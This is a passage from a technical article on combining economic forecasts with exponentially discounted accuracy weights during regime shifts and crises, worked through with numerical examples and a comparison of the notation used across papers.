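# Exponentially weighted forecast combination in regime shifts and crises

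## Combining forecasts, and why crises make it hard

A forecast combination is a weighted average of several forecasts of the same quantity. Forecasters use combinations for retail sales, energy demand, economic growth and epidemics, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022). *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces the idea to Laplace, who in the 1810s derived a formula for combining two estimates but judged it unusable because he did not know the distribution of the errors.

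The modern theory starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). Bates and Granger observed that statisticians and businessmen who hold two forecasts of the same event usually try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this unwise when the aim is to forecast well, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some information of its own. It may use variables that the other leaves out or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They proposed combining the two forecasts, with weights based on the past errors of each.

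Combining forecasts is difficult in a crisis because errors from calm years may be a poor guide to who will forecast well in a recession, and hardly any other errors are available in its first months.

### Errors, loss and a worked example

*Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) reworks one of Bates and Granger's examples, in which two simple models forecast an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector a year ahead. In the linear trend, output rises by the same amount each year, and in the exponential trend, it rises by the same percentage. For 1961, the linear trend gave 112.8 and the exponential trend 117.4. Their simple average, which weights the forecasts equally, was 115.1. The actual index was 116.0.

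A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the errors were 3.2 for the linear trend, −1.4 for the exponential trend and 0.9 for the average. The average was more accurate than either model because the linear forecast was too low and the exponential forecast was too high. In 1962 both forecasts were too low, by 7.0 and 1.8, so the average was too low by 4.4, better than one model and worse than the other.

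Loss is the penalty for an error, usually its square. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of these squares over many forecasts, and its square root, the RMSFE, is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. Squaring gives large misses much more weight. A forecaster who misses by 1 in nineteen quarters and by 10 in the twentieth has an MSFE of 5.95, and 84% of it comes from the last quarter. Any accuracy figure for a period that includes a crisis may therefore depend mostly on a few crisis observations.

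### Three kinds of weights

The simple average needs no information about the forecasters. With N forecasts, each gets a weight of 1/N.

Weights based on past accuracy are larger for forecasters who have made smaller errors. The usual rule makes each weight proportional to one divided by the forecaster's past MSFE, so two forecasters with past MSFEs of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Whoever combines the forecasts must decide which past errors to count. Bates and Granger suggested several answers, which Wang and colleagues set out in general form. One uses only the errors in a window of recent periods. Another, exponentially weighted combination, keeps all the errors but counts older ones geometrically less. The discount factor (δ), a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the old errors fade.

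Optimal weights minimise the expected squared error of the combined forecast. They depend on the variances and correlations of the individual forecast errors, which are unknown, so the combiner must estimate them from past data.

### The optimal weight on two forecasts

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero in the long run. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances of their errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. Forecast 1 gets the weight w and forecast 2 gets 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combination is then

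w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The first two terms come from each forecaster's own errors and the last from the tendency of the two to err together. Plotted against w, the expression is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom of the U, which is Bates and Granger's formula:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The weight on forecast 1 approaches one as the error variance of forecast 2 grows. If the two are equally accurate, each gets a weight of one half, whatever the correlation (unless ρ = 1, when their errors are identical and the weights make no difference). If their accuracy differs, the weights also depend on the correlation. The table shows a case in which forecast 1 has an error variance of 1 and forecast 2 a variance of 4, so using forecast 1 alone gives an MSFE of 1.

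| Correlation ρ | Optimal weight on forecaster 1 | Optimal weight on forecaster 2 | MSFE, optimal weights | MSFE, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Mixing in a forecast four times as bad can still help. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, points out that combining helps in general, except when the better forecast's optimal weight is exactly one, as in the third row. At higher correlations, the weight on the worse forecast turns negative. At a correlation of 0.8, the two forecasters make largely the same mistakes, but forecaster 2's are larger, so subtracting a third of forecast 2 cancels part of the shared error. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general condition that both weights lie between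 zero and one only while the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is one half.

The formula also shows how the three kinds of weights are related. If the combiner sets the correlation ρ to zero, w becomes σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is the rule based on past accuracy. If the combiner also treats the two forecasts as equally accurate, w becomes one half. Each step discards information that would improve the combined forecast if it were correct. But the combiner has to estimate the variances and the correlation, and errors in those estimates are a leading explanation of the forecast combination puzzle, the repeated finding that the simple average matches or beats weights estimated from past errors.

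### What a regime shift does to a combination

A regime shift is a lasting change in how the forecast quantity behaves. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, mentions the sharp fall in the volatility of many economic series in the mid-1980s and the abrupt change in the relationships among them during the recession of 2007–09. Such a change is a danger for a combination because it can alter how the forecasters rank by accuracy.

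Rossi stresses that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. A shock that adds the same amount to every forecaster's MSFE does not change their ranking. But the ranking can change even if the relationships between variables stay the same. Suppose that credit conditions always affect output in the same way but hardly vary for ten years. A model that leaves them out loses almost no accuracy in that decade, then fails badly when credit tightens sharply.

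The output index contains a reversal of this kind. The linear trend was closer to the outcome in each year from 1956 to 1960, with an RMSFE of 1.0 over the five years against 3.1 for the exponential trend. The exponential trend was closer in each year from 1961 to 1965, with an RMSFE of 1.7 against 6.9 for the linear trend. The index had been rising by about 4 points a year in the late 1950s and rose by about 7 a year from 1960 on. Perhaps the sector entered a new regime, or its growth had been exponential all along and the straight line had fit well for a while by chance. Someone combining the forecasts in 1961 could not have known which, and would have faced the same problem either way.

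The next table shows how accuracy-based weights would have performed. Each year's weights come from applying the inverse-MSFE rule to the errors that Clements reports for the previous five years.

| Year forecast | Weight on linear trend | Error, linear | Error, exponential | Error, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.89 | 3.2 | −1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1962 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 1963 | 0.40 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
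| 1964 | 0.22 | 6.1 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1965 | 0.09 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The linear trend had its greatest weight in the year its run of success ended. The exponential trend got the larger weight only in the forecast for 1963, after the linear trend had accumulated two years of losses. Any scheme that learns from errors has this delay, because a change in the ranking shows only after the errors have occurred. A shorter window would have shifted the weights sooner, but it would also have let one unusual year swing them.

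A temporary crisis can leave the combination relying on the wrong track record twice. When the crisis begins, the weights still reflect how forecasters performed in normal conditions. They then shift toward the forecasters who do well during the crisis, so they are wrong again when conditions return to normal.

### The order of events, and look-ahead

In real time, a combination goes through the same cycle every period:

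1. Each forecaster issues a forecast of the next outcome.
2. The combiner fixes the weights, using only errors already observed, and issues the combined forecast.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The combiner computes each forecaster's loss and updates the weights for the next round.

A forecast's error often becomes known more than one period after the forecast is issued. If forecasts are made three quarters ahead, the newest error available to the combiner comes from a forecast issued at least three quarters earlier. Statistical offices also take time to publish figures such as gross domestic product, and later revise them.

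Researchers usually judge a combination method by a backtest, in which they replay it on historical data. A backtest has look-ahead if it uses information that was not available when the forecast would have been made. For example, fixed weights of 0.16 on the linear trend and 0.84 on the exponential trend give a smaller total squared error for the output index from 1950 to 1965 than either model alone. Clements notes that these weights are not feasible, because calculating them requires the full set of errors. Someone forecasting in 1958 would have needed to know how badly the linear trend would do in the 1960s.

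Look-ahead can be harder to spot than this. A backtest may score forecasters against revised figures and then use those scores to set the next period's weights, although only the first estimates were available at the time. It may include forecasts that were not yet public. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes its staff's "Greenbook" forecasts after a five-year delay, as Rossi notes. Or the researcher may try several discount factors and report the one that did best. Any of these can make a method look better than it is. The problem is worse in a crisis, because a few very large errors dominate the MSFE, and a little advance knowledge of which forecasters would avoid them can decide the comparison.

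### Two similar ideas that are different

Exponential weighting of forecasters is easy to confuse with exponential smoothing, which produces a single model's forecast from past data. In the simplest form of smoothing, the new forecast equals a fraction a of the latest observation plus 1 − a times the previous forecast, so older observations count geometrically less. An exponentially weighted combination applies the same arithmetic to the past losses of several forecasters, whose forecasts can come from any method. In an early study from 1963, which Clements describes, Barnard combined forecasts of airline passenger miles from an exponential smoothing model and another statistical model. Smoothing produced one of the forecasts, but Barnard weighted the two equally, regardless of their past accuracy.

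The other source of confusion is the practice of weighting forecasts by how recent they are. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, computes its community prediction as a recency-weighted median of users' forecasts. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) explains why the weights might fall exponentially with age. If news that makes earlier forecasts obsolete arrives at a constant rate, the chance that a forecast is still up to date shrinks by the same proportion with every step back in time. These weights don't depend on skill, and the data used in the paper don't distinguish individual forecasters. A novice's forecast from this morning therefore outweighs one made last week by someone with an excellent record. An exponentially weighted combination may use forecasts that all date from the same day, and the age that matters is that of the evidence about forecasters' skill.

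### Three views

Forecasters disagree about how to use past errors when conditions may be changing. Some argue for weighting forecasters by recent accuracy, since one who has begun to do better will probably continue long enough for the extra weight to improve the combination. Others argue for keeping the simple average, since past errors are too few and too noisy to show who will be best next, especially in a crisis. A third group argues for estimating the optimal weights and modeling the change itself, since correlations between errors are informative and a rule that only discounts old errors does not explain when or why the ranking of forecasters shifts.

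## How exponential weights are computed and what the discount factor does

An exponentially weighted combination needs one running total for each forecaster. When an outcome arrives, the combiner multiplies the forecaster's old total by the discount factor δ and adds the new loss:

L(t) = δL(t − 1) + loss(t)

L(t) is the forecaster's discounted loss after period t, and it starts at zero. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

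L(t) = loss(t) + δ·loss(t − 1) + δ²·loss(t − 2) + …

so a loss from n periods ago counts δⁿ times as much as a new one. If δ is 0.9 and a forecaster's first three losses are 4, 1 and 1, the total goes from 4 to 4.6 to 5.14, and the initial loss of 4 contributes only 3.24 of the final figure. With δ = 1 nothing fades and L is an ordinary sum. With δ = 0 only the latest loss counts.

Two numbers make δ easier to interpret. The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln δ, is the number of periods it takes for a loss to count half as much as a new one. The effective memory, 1/(1 − δ), is the sum of all the weights 1 + δ + δ² + …

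| δ | Half-life (periods) | Effective memory (periods) | Influence of a loss 12 periods old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4% |

Chernov and Zhdanov (2010) point out in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* that if no single loss exceeds 1, the discounted total loss cannot exceed the effective memory, 1/(1 − δ). A forecaster can therefore build only a limited lead over the others, however long a calm period lasts.

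The half-life that δ implies in calendar time depends on the frequency of the data. At δ = 0.95 it is about two weeks in daily data, just over a year in monthly data and more than three years in quarterly data. To keep the same half-life when moving from monthly to quarterly data, a forecaster has to cube δ, which turns 0.95 into 0.86.

### From losses to weights

There are two main ways to turn the totals into weights. The inverse form applies Bates and Granger's inverse-MSFE rule to the discounted losses:

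wᵢ = (1/Lᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ)

With squared errors, dividing each L by the sum of its discount weights would give a discounted MSFE. The divisor is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels.

The exponential form puts the loss in an exponent:

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ)

The learning rate η sets how strongly a given difference in loss changes the weights. At η = 0 the result is the simple average, and at very high η almost all the weight goes to the forecaster with the lowest L. The term "exponentially weighted" is unfortunate here because it refers to the fading of old losses, which either form can have, and the exponential form also works without fading. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes the exponential form without fading, with η applied to each forecaster's undiscounted cumulative loss.

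For two forecasters A and B with losses L_A and L_B, the relative weight w_A/w_B is L_B/L_A in the inverse form and exp(η(L_B − L_A)) in the exponential form. So the relative weight depends on the ratio of the losses in the inverse form and on their difference in the exponential form.

Exponential weights, unlike inverse weights, depend on the units of the forecasts. If a forecaster of interest rates switches from percentage points to basis points, every squared error grows by a factor of 10,000. The exponential weights then change as if η had grown by the same factor, so a value of η is meaningful only relative to the scale of the losses.

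The two forms also respond differently to shocks that hit every forecaster. Suppose L is 10 for A and 20 for B. The inverse form gives A a weight of 0.67, and the exponential form with η = 0.1 gives 0.73. If a crisis then adds 100 to both totals, the exponential weights do not change, because the difference is still 10. A's inverse weight falls to 0.52, because the ratio of 110 to 120 is close to 1. A crisis that every forecaster misses by a similar amount therefore pushes inverse weights toward the simple average, even if the differences between the forecasters' totals stay the same.

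The exponential form starts with equal weights, when every L is zero, whereas the inverse form is undefined until each forecaster has made an error. The inverse form can also produce extreme weights when the memory is very short. In the output index discussed above, the exponential trend forecast had an error of 0.0 in 1965, so inverse weights based only on that year's errors would have put the entire weight on it for 1966.

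Some researchers use the inverse of the RMSFE instead of the inverse of the MSFE, which makes the weights more equal. Two forecasters with past MSFEs of 1 and 4 then get weights of 0.67 and 0.33 rather than 0.8 and 0.2. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a doctoral thesis on estimating Singapore's current GDP growth, uses this version. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (Liu and Cheng, 2026) also uses it, for forecasts of US Treasury yields.

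### Dynamic model averaging

In the exponential form, the combiner can update the weights directly and forget the totals. Substituting the recursion for L into the formula gives

new weight ∝ (old weight)^δ × exp(−η × new loss)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the weights must still be rescaled to sum to one. Chernov and Zhdanov, who write α for δ, use an update of this kind. Raising the old weights to a power below one brings them closer together. With δ = 0.9, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.88 and 0.12 before the new losses come in.

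Dynamic model averaging follows the same pattern. In 2010, Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed it for situations where the best model is uncertain and can change, and applied it to a cold rolling mill. Each model issues a probability density for the next outcome, not just a single number. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, set out the update in two steps, given here with δ in place of their α:

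1. After the outcome y arrives, multiply each model's weight by the density pᵢ(y) that the model had assigned to it, and rescale the products to sum to one.
2. Raise each result to the power δ and rescale again. These are the weights for the next forecast.

The multiplication is Bayes' rule, and with δ = 1 the method is ordinary Bayesian model averaging. Raising the weights to the power δ discounts past evidence. In logarithms, the two steps together are the exponential form with −ln p as the loss and η equal to δ. The learning rate is δ rather than 1 because the second step flattens the newest evidence along with the old. Bernaciak and Griffin also give a generalised version that leaves the newest loss undiscounted, so η is 1. The two versions are close when δ is near 1 and very different when it is near 0.

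If the densities are normal with the same standard deviation σ, −ln p is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The learning rate on squared errors is then δ/(2σ²), so the weights respond more strongly to a given miss when the densities are narrow.

Two details can complicate comparisons between applications. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) explains that the method has two forgetting factors, one for how quickly each model updates its coefficients and one for the model weights. Only the second corresponds to δ. The original method also adds a small constant to the weights so that none reaches zero. Bernaciak and Griffin report that most later work drops this constant, although it can critically affect how the weights move.

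### AFTER

Yang (2004), in *Combining Forecasting Procedures*, studied another relative of the exponential form, known as AFTER, for "aggregated forecast through exponential reweighting". He designed it to forecast nearly as well as the best of the candidates without knowing in advance which one that is. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2015), in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, give the general formula. If the errors are normal and the initial weights equal, it becomes

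wᵢ ∝ [Π 1/σ̂ᵢ(s)] × exp(−½ Σ eᵢ(s)²/σ̂ᵢ(s)²)

where the product and the sum run over past periods s, eᵢ(s) is forecaster i's error in period s, and σ̂ᵢ(s) is the standard deviation of that forecaster's errors before period s.

AFTER has no discount factor. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes it as a recursion in which each forecast's new weight is its old weight times the density it assigned to the latest outcome, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This is dynamic model averaging without the discounting step, so δ is 1 and evidence from a calm decade never loses weight.

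Dividing each error by the forecaster's own σ̂ removes the problem of units, but it also changes how accuracy affects the weights. The squared ratios average about 1 for accurate and inaccurate forecasters alike, so in a stable period the weights differ mainly because of the product of 1/σ̂ terms, not the exponent. If B's errors are typically 20% larger than A's, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of about 1.2 every period, and after 20 periods A has 97% of the weight.

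Small changes to the formula can undo this. Liu and Cheng use a version, also called AFTER, with a 24-month window, a single factor of 1/σ̂, and a σ̂ calculated from the same 24 errors that appear in the exponent. The exponent is then almost the same for all unbiased forecasters, so a 20% difference in error size gives A just 55% of the weight.

The assumed distribution of errors matters most in a crisis. If a forecaster misses by ten times its usual scale, the logarithm of its weight falls by 50 relative to a perfect forecast under a normal distribution, and by 10 under the double-exponential distribution, which penalises absolute errors. Cheng and colleagues developed a version for heavier tails that uses Student's t-distribution. With three degrees of freedom, the fall is about 7. A fall of 50 effectively eliminates a forecaster, and without discounting, that forecaster can recover only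 if the others fail comparably.

### How long a new leader takes to overtake

The effect of δ is easiest to see in a worked example. Suppose that forecaster A beats forecaster B by 1 unit of loss per period during a long calm. A crisis then begins, in which B beats A by 5 units per period. Let D be A's lead, L_B − L_A. By the end of the calm it has settled at

D = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

After k periods of crisis, the old lead has shrunk by a factor of δᵏ. The crisis losses have meanwhile contributed −5(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹), which equals −5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Adding the two parts gives

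D = (6δᵏ − 5)/(1 − δ)

B overtakes A when D reaches zero, at δᵏ = 5/6, or k = ln(5/6)/ln δ. For δ = 0.9, k is about 1.7, so B is ahead after the second crisis loss.

The learning rate η does not affect when B overtakes, because the forecaster with the lower discounted loss has the larger weight whatever η is. This also holds for the inverse form, so B overtakes at the same moment there.

If A's margin in the calm is a and B's margin in the crisis is b, the condition becomes δᵏ = b/(a + b). When the margins are equal, the right-hand side is one half, so B overtakes A after exactly one half-life.

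| δ | A's lead after a long calm | B overtakes if it wins by 5 | B overtakes if it wins by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1st crisis period | 2nd |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2nd | 7th |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4th | 14th |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19th | 69th |

A large reversal can thus change the ranking quickly even with a fairly long memory, while a mild one takes years in quarterly data unless δ is low. Without discounting, the delay depends on how long the calm lasted. After 100 calm periods, A would lead by 100, and B would need 21 crisis periods to get ahead, or 41 after 200 calm periods.

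These counts refer to losses already observed. With quarterly forecasts made a year ahead and δ = 0.9, the weights favour B after the second crisis quarter, but the first forecast that uses these weights is for the sixth quarter.

The weights can take longer to shift back after a crisis. Suppose the crisis lasts six periods and the old conditions then return, with A again winning by 1. With δ = 0.9, B has a lead of 18 when the crisis ends, and A regains the larger weight only in the tenth period afterward. With δ = 0.95, it also takes ten periods, because B's lead is smaller but fades more slowly. With δ = 0.99, B never overtakes A, so A has the larger weight throughout the crisis, when B forecasts better, and still has it when the old conditions return.

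Chernov and Zhdanov allow the discount factor δ to change every period and suggest "mild restarts", in which δ is 1 most of the time and much lower at critical moments. If δ in the example is normally 0.99 but the combiner lowers it to 0.1 for the first crisis period only, A's lead falls from 100 to 5 in one step, and B overtakes in the second period instead of the nineteenth. The combiner must recognise the critical moment when it comes.

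### How far the weights swing

δ determines when B overtakes A, and η determines how much that changes the combined forecast. The next table shows B's weight through the crisis with δ = 0.9. The inverse form depends on the losses themselves, not just the margins, so we assume A's loss is 1 per period in the calm and 7 in the crisis, while B's is 2 throughout.

| Crisis periods observed | A's lead D | B's weight, η = 0.05 | B's weight, η = 0.5 | B's weight, inverse form |
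|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −6.3 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −10.6 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 6 | −18.1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

B's weight passes one half in the same period in all three columns. With η = 0.05, the combination stays close to the simple average throughout. With η = 0.5, it is almost entirely A's forecast before the crisis and B's forecast by the third or fourth period. A high learning rate therefore looks fast because the weights change so much. It is also riskier at the start of the crisis, when B's weight is 0.01, compared with 0.38 under η = 0.05.

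The inverse form gives weights close to those for η = 0.05 here only because B's losses stay low. If the crisis hurt both forecasters, with losses of 25 for A and 20 for B, the margins between their losses and the exponential weights would be the same as before, but B's inverse weight after six periods would be 0.54 instead of 0.66.

### The cost of a short memory

A low δ, like a short window, makes the weights noisier. Suppose A and B are equally good, with independent normal errors, so the best weights are one half each. Their discounted losses will still differ by chance, and a combination with a low δ will shift weight toward whichever forecast happened to have smaller recent errors. A discounted MSFE is about as precise as a plain average of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) squared errors, which is 199 errors for δ = 0.99, 39 for 0.95, 19 for 0.9 and fewer than 6 for 0.7.

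*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) likewise notes that estimating optimal weights from too small a sample inflates the variance of the combined forecast. The trade-off is familiar in other fields that use forgetting factors. In *Time-varying information measures*, a study of interactions between the brain and the heart, raising the factor from 0.9 toward 1 reduced the variance of the estimates overall but increased their bias and slowed their response to changes.

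This noise affects the weights differently in each form. The next table compares two situations. In the first, A is better, with a loss of 1 per period against 2 for B, and the table shows A's weight after many periods. In the second, the forecasters are equally good, with an error variance of 1, and the table shows the approximate weight of whichever one has had a lucky run of one standard deviation. The exponential form uses a learning rate of 0.05 in both situations.

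| δ | Better forecaster, exponential | Better forecaster, inverse | Lucky forecaster, exponential | Lucky forecaster, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Under the inverse form, real differences in skill affect the weights equally at every δ, but luck affects them more as a lower δ shortens the memory. At δ = 0.7, a lucky forecaster gets more weight than one whose expected loss is half its competitor's.

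In the exponential form with η fixed, lowering δ pushes the weights toward equality, whether the forecasters differ through skill or luck, because discounting limits how large the gap between their accumulated losses can grow. An advantage of 1 per period accumulates to 100 when δ is 0.99 but only to 3.3 when δ is 0.7, and η multiplies this total. So someone who lowers δ to react faster also moves the combination closer to the simple average, perhaps without realising it.

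Bernaciak and Griffin write that lower values of the discount factor δ lead to large changes in the weights, and also that the weights become equal as δ approaches zero. These remarks seem to conflict, but a low δ makes the weights change quickly while narrowing the range in which they move. In dynamic model averaging, the range shrinks to zero because the learning rate falls with δ. If the learning rate η stays fixed, the weights at δ = 0 still depend on the latest loss.

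The combiner can change the speed alone by making η proportional to 1 − δ, which amounts to applying the exponential form to the discounted average loss instead of the discounted sum. With η = 1 − δ, the better forecaster's weight in the table would be 0.73 at every δ. The lucky forecaster's weights would match those of the inverse form, so they would again be noisier with a short memory.

With two forecasters, the noise raises the MSFE moderately. If their errors are independent with variance 1, equal weights give an MSFE of 0.50. Weights of 0.61 and 0.39 raise it by about 5%, and weights of 0.70 and 0.30 raise it by 16%. But this loss of accuracy occurs in every calm period, while a short memory helps only when the forecasters' ranking changes.

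### One symbol for two jobs

The literature does not always distinguish the discount factor from the learning rate. Attolico calls η a "learning rate (or decay parameter)" and writes that larger values amplify the penalty for recent mistakes. But his formula applies η to each model's cumulative loss, for which he suggests a sum of squared errors. That sum weights old and recent errors equally, so a larger η amplifies the penalty for both.

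Later in the thesis, Attolico gives a different formula for the loss. It uses absolute errors and multiplies an error from n periods ago by exp(−ηn), so the discount factor is exp(−η). He then multiplies the loss by the same η to convert it into weights. His step-by-step description, however, adds each new squared error to the running total, as in the earlier formula.

The two formulas can give very different results. The next table compares them on the example above after 100 calm periods, with the same margins of loss in each case.

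| η | A's weight at end of calm, summed loss | A's weight at end of calm, decayed loss | B overtakes, summed loss | B overtakes, decayed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 21st crisis period | 4th |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 21st | 1st |

With a summed loss, raising η tenfold makes the weights more extreme but does not make the overtaking happen sooner. With a decayed loss, it makes the overtaking happen sooner and hardly affects the weights in the calm period. If a high η did well in a crisis, a reader could therefore conclude that it helps to forget quickly or to bet heavily on the leader, depending on which formula was used. Changing from squared to absolute errors makes a further difference, because a miss of 10 adds 100 to a total of squared errors and 10 to a total of absolute errors.

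The same letters also have different meanings in different papers. In *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, van Eijk and Ghosh (2025) combine analysts' forecasts of company revenue and use λ for what they call a discounting factor. They multiply a loss from n periods ago by exp(−λn), so a higher λ means faster forgetting, whereas a higher δ means slower forgetting. In *Combining Forecasts for Universally Optimal Performance*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues use λ for the learning rate in their AFTER formula. One of Liu and Cheng's versions of AFTER has a δ of 19/21, but it discounts only the errors that go into the variance estimate. The squared errors in the exponent all count equally within the 24-month window.

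| Source | Symbol | Meaning in terms of δ and η |
|---|---|---|
| Chernov and Zhdanov | α | δ |
| Bernaciak and Griffin | α | δ |
| van Eijk and Ghosh | λ | δ = exp(−λ) |
| Qian and colleagues, on AFTER | λ | η, applied to standardised errors, with δ = 1 |
| Attolico, summed loss | η | η, with δ = 1 |
| Attolico, decayed loss | η | η, and also δ = exp(−η) |
| Liu and Cheng | δ | discount for the variance estimate only |

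A reported value of 0.05 could mean a half-life of about 14 periods if it is van Eijk and Ghosh's λ, almost complete forgetting after one period if it is Chernov and Zhdanov's α, or no forgetting if it is a learning rate on a summed loss.

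## The case for weights that follow recent accuracy

Forecasters are good at different things. A model that uses credit data may do best when banks stop lending, and one that extrapolates recent growth may do best in a steady expansion. If conditions usually last longer than the gap between forecasts, the latest errors show which forecasters do well in current conditions. The combiner needs no extra data to calculate these errors and does not have to detect, explain or model a regime shift.

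Weighting forecasts by recent accuracy can help even if that accuracy persists only a little. Suppose that every quarter one of two forecasts is exactly right and the other misses by 1, and that last quarter's winner wins again with probability p. The simple average always misses by one half, so its squared error is 0.25. Giving last quarter's winner a weight of p lowers the expected squared error to p(1 − p), which is below 0.25 whenever p is above one half. It is 0.24 for p = 0.6 and 0.16 for p = 0.8. Giving the winner all the weight is much riskier, because the expected squared error is then 1 − p, which beats the simple average only if p is above 0.75. This supports a moderate tilt toward recent winners, though the gain is small unless winners tend to keep winning.

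### Bates and Granger's schemes

The idea of weighting forecasts by their recent accuracy is as old as the modern theory of forecast combination. *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (Granger, 1989) traces Granger's paper with Bates to Barnard's airline forecasts. Barnard had found that the new Box–Jenkins method, which models statistically how a series depends on its own past, was more accurate than exponential smoothing. But a simple average of the two forecasts beat both, and the obvious next question was whether unequal weights would do better still.

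Bates and Granger tried five ways of setting the weights from past errors, which Wang and colleagues write out for any number of forecasts.

| Scheme | Errors that count | Uses correlations? |
|---|---|---|
| Window | The most recent few, equally | No |
| Window with correlations | The most recent few, equally | Yes |
| Smoothed weights | As in the window scheme, but each new weight is an average of the previous weight and the window weight | No |
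| Discounted | All, with older errors counting geometrically less | No |
| Discounted with correlations | All, with older errors counting geometrically less | Yes |

The discounted scheme is the inverse form of exponential weighting. Wang and colleagues write it with a factor γ of at least 1 that inflates recent errors instead of shrinking old ones. The two versions are equivalent when the discount factor δ equals 1/γ, so a γ of 1.25 corresponds to a δ of 0.8.

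The smoothed scheme makes the weights steadier but slower to adjust. In the output index example, the five-year window gave the linear trend weights of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.40 in 1961, 1962 and 1963. Averaging each new weight equally with the previous one would have given it a weight of 0.61 in 1963, and the combined forecast would have missed by 6.5 instead of 5.2.

Bates and Granger's main conclusion from the airline data in *The Combination of Forecasts* was that a combination can have a lower MSFE than either original forecast. This supports combining forecasts, but Barnard's data had already shown the same benefit with equal weights. The case for weights that follow recent accuracy requires evidence that they beat the simple average.

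Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, compared five procedures for estimating weights and found that two were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the simple average. Singling out the best two after seeing the results somewhat overstates their advantage, since a forecaster would have had to choose beforehand. According to Clemen, the study also confirmed Newbold and Granger's earlier finding that combiners usually do better to ignore correlations when they calculate weights, as the inverse form does.

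Clemen's survey of applications includes results for and against adaptive weights. Agnew combined the economic forecasts of the Blue Chip panel with weights that he updated sequentially by Bayes' rule, and the combined forecast beat both the panel's average and its median. Bessler and Brandt forecast cattle, hog and broiler prices with an econometric model and a statistical one. Combining the two forecasts with adaptive weights beat either model alone, but a simple average did better still.

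### Structural change

Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, made explicit that a break that changes the error variances also changes the optimal weights. In the earlier example with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 4, the optimal weights were 0.8 and 0.2. If a break swaps the variances and the combiner keeps the old weights, the MSFE rises from 0.80 to 2.60. Switching the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 returns the MSFE to 0.80, while the simple average has an MSFE of 1.25 both before and after the break.

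Diebold and Pauly regressed outcomes on past forecasts and used the coefficients as weights. An ordinary regression treats every past period alike. According to Wang and colleagues, Diebold and Pauly instead gave recent periods more influence, or let the coefficients change over time, either along a curve or randomly. In numerical examples with several types of structural change, time-varying weights substantially improved the forecasts.

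These examples build in the change the method is meant to handle. They show how much moving weights can help after a break, but not how often breaks occur or how large they are. Wang and colleagues also warn that discounting and short windows work poorly when the forecasters' errors have stable variances and correlations. Deutsch, Granger and Teräsvirta (1994), in *The combination of forecasts using changing weights*, used real data and estimated the regimes as well as the weights. Their combinations had smaller out-of-sample squared errors in two examples, sometimes substantially smaller.

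### A guarantee without assumptions

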